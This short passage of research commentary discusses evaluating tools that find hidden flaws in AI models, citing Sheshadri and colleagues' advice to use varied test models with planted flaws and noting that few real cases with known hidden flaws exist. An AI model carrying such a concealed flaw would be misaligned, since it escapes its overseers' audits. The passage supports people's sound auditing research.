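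Sheshadri and colleagues recommend using many kinds of test model, which makes a tool less likely to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one training method. But this can't show that any of the test models resembles a future model with a flaw that nobody planted. To check that, researchers would need real cases in which they already knew the hidden flaw, and they have very few.
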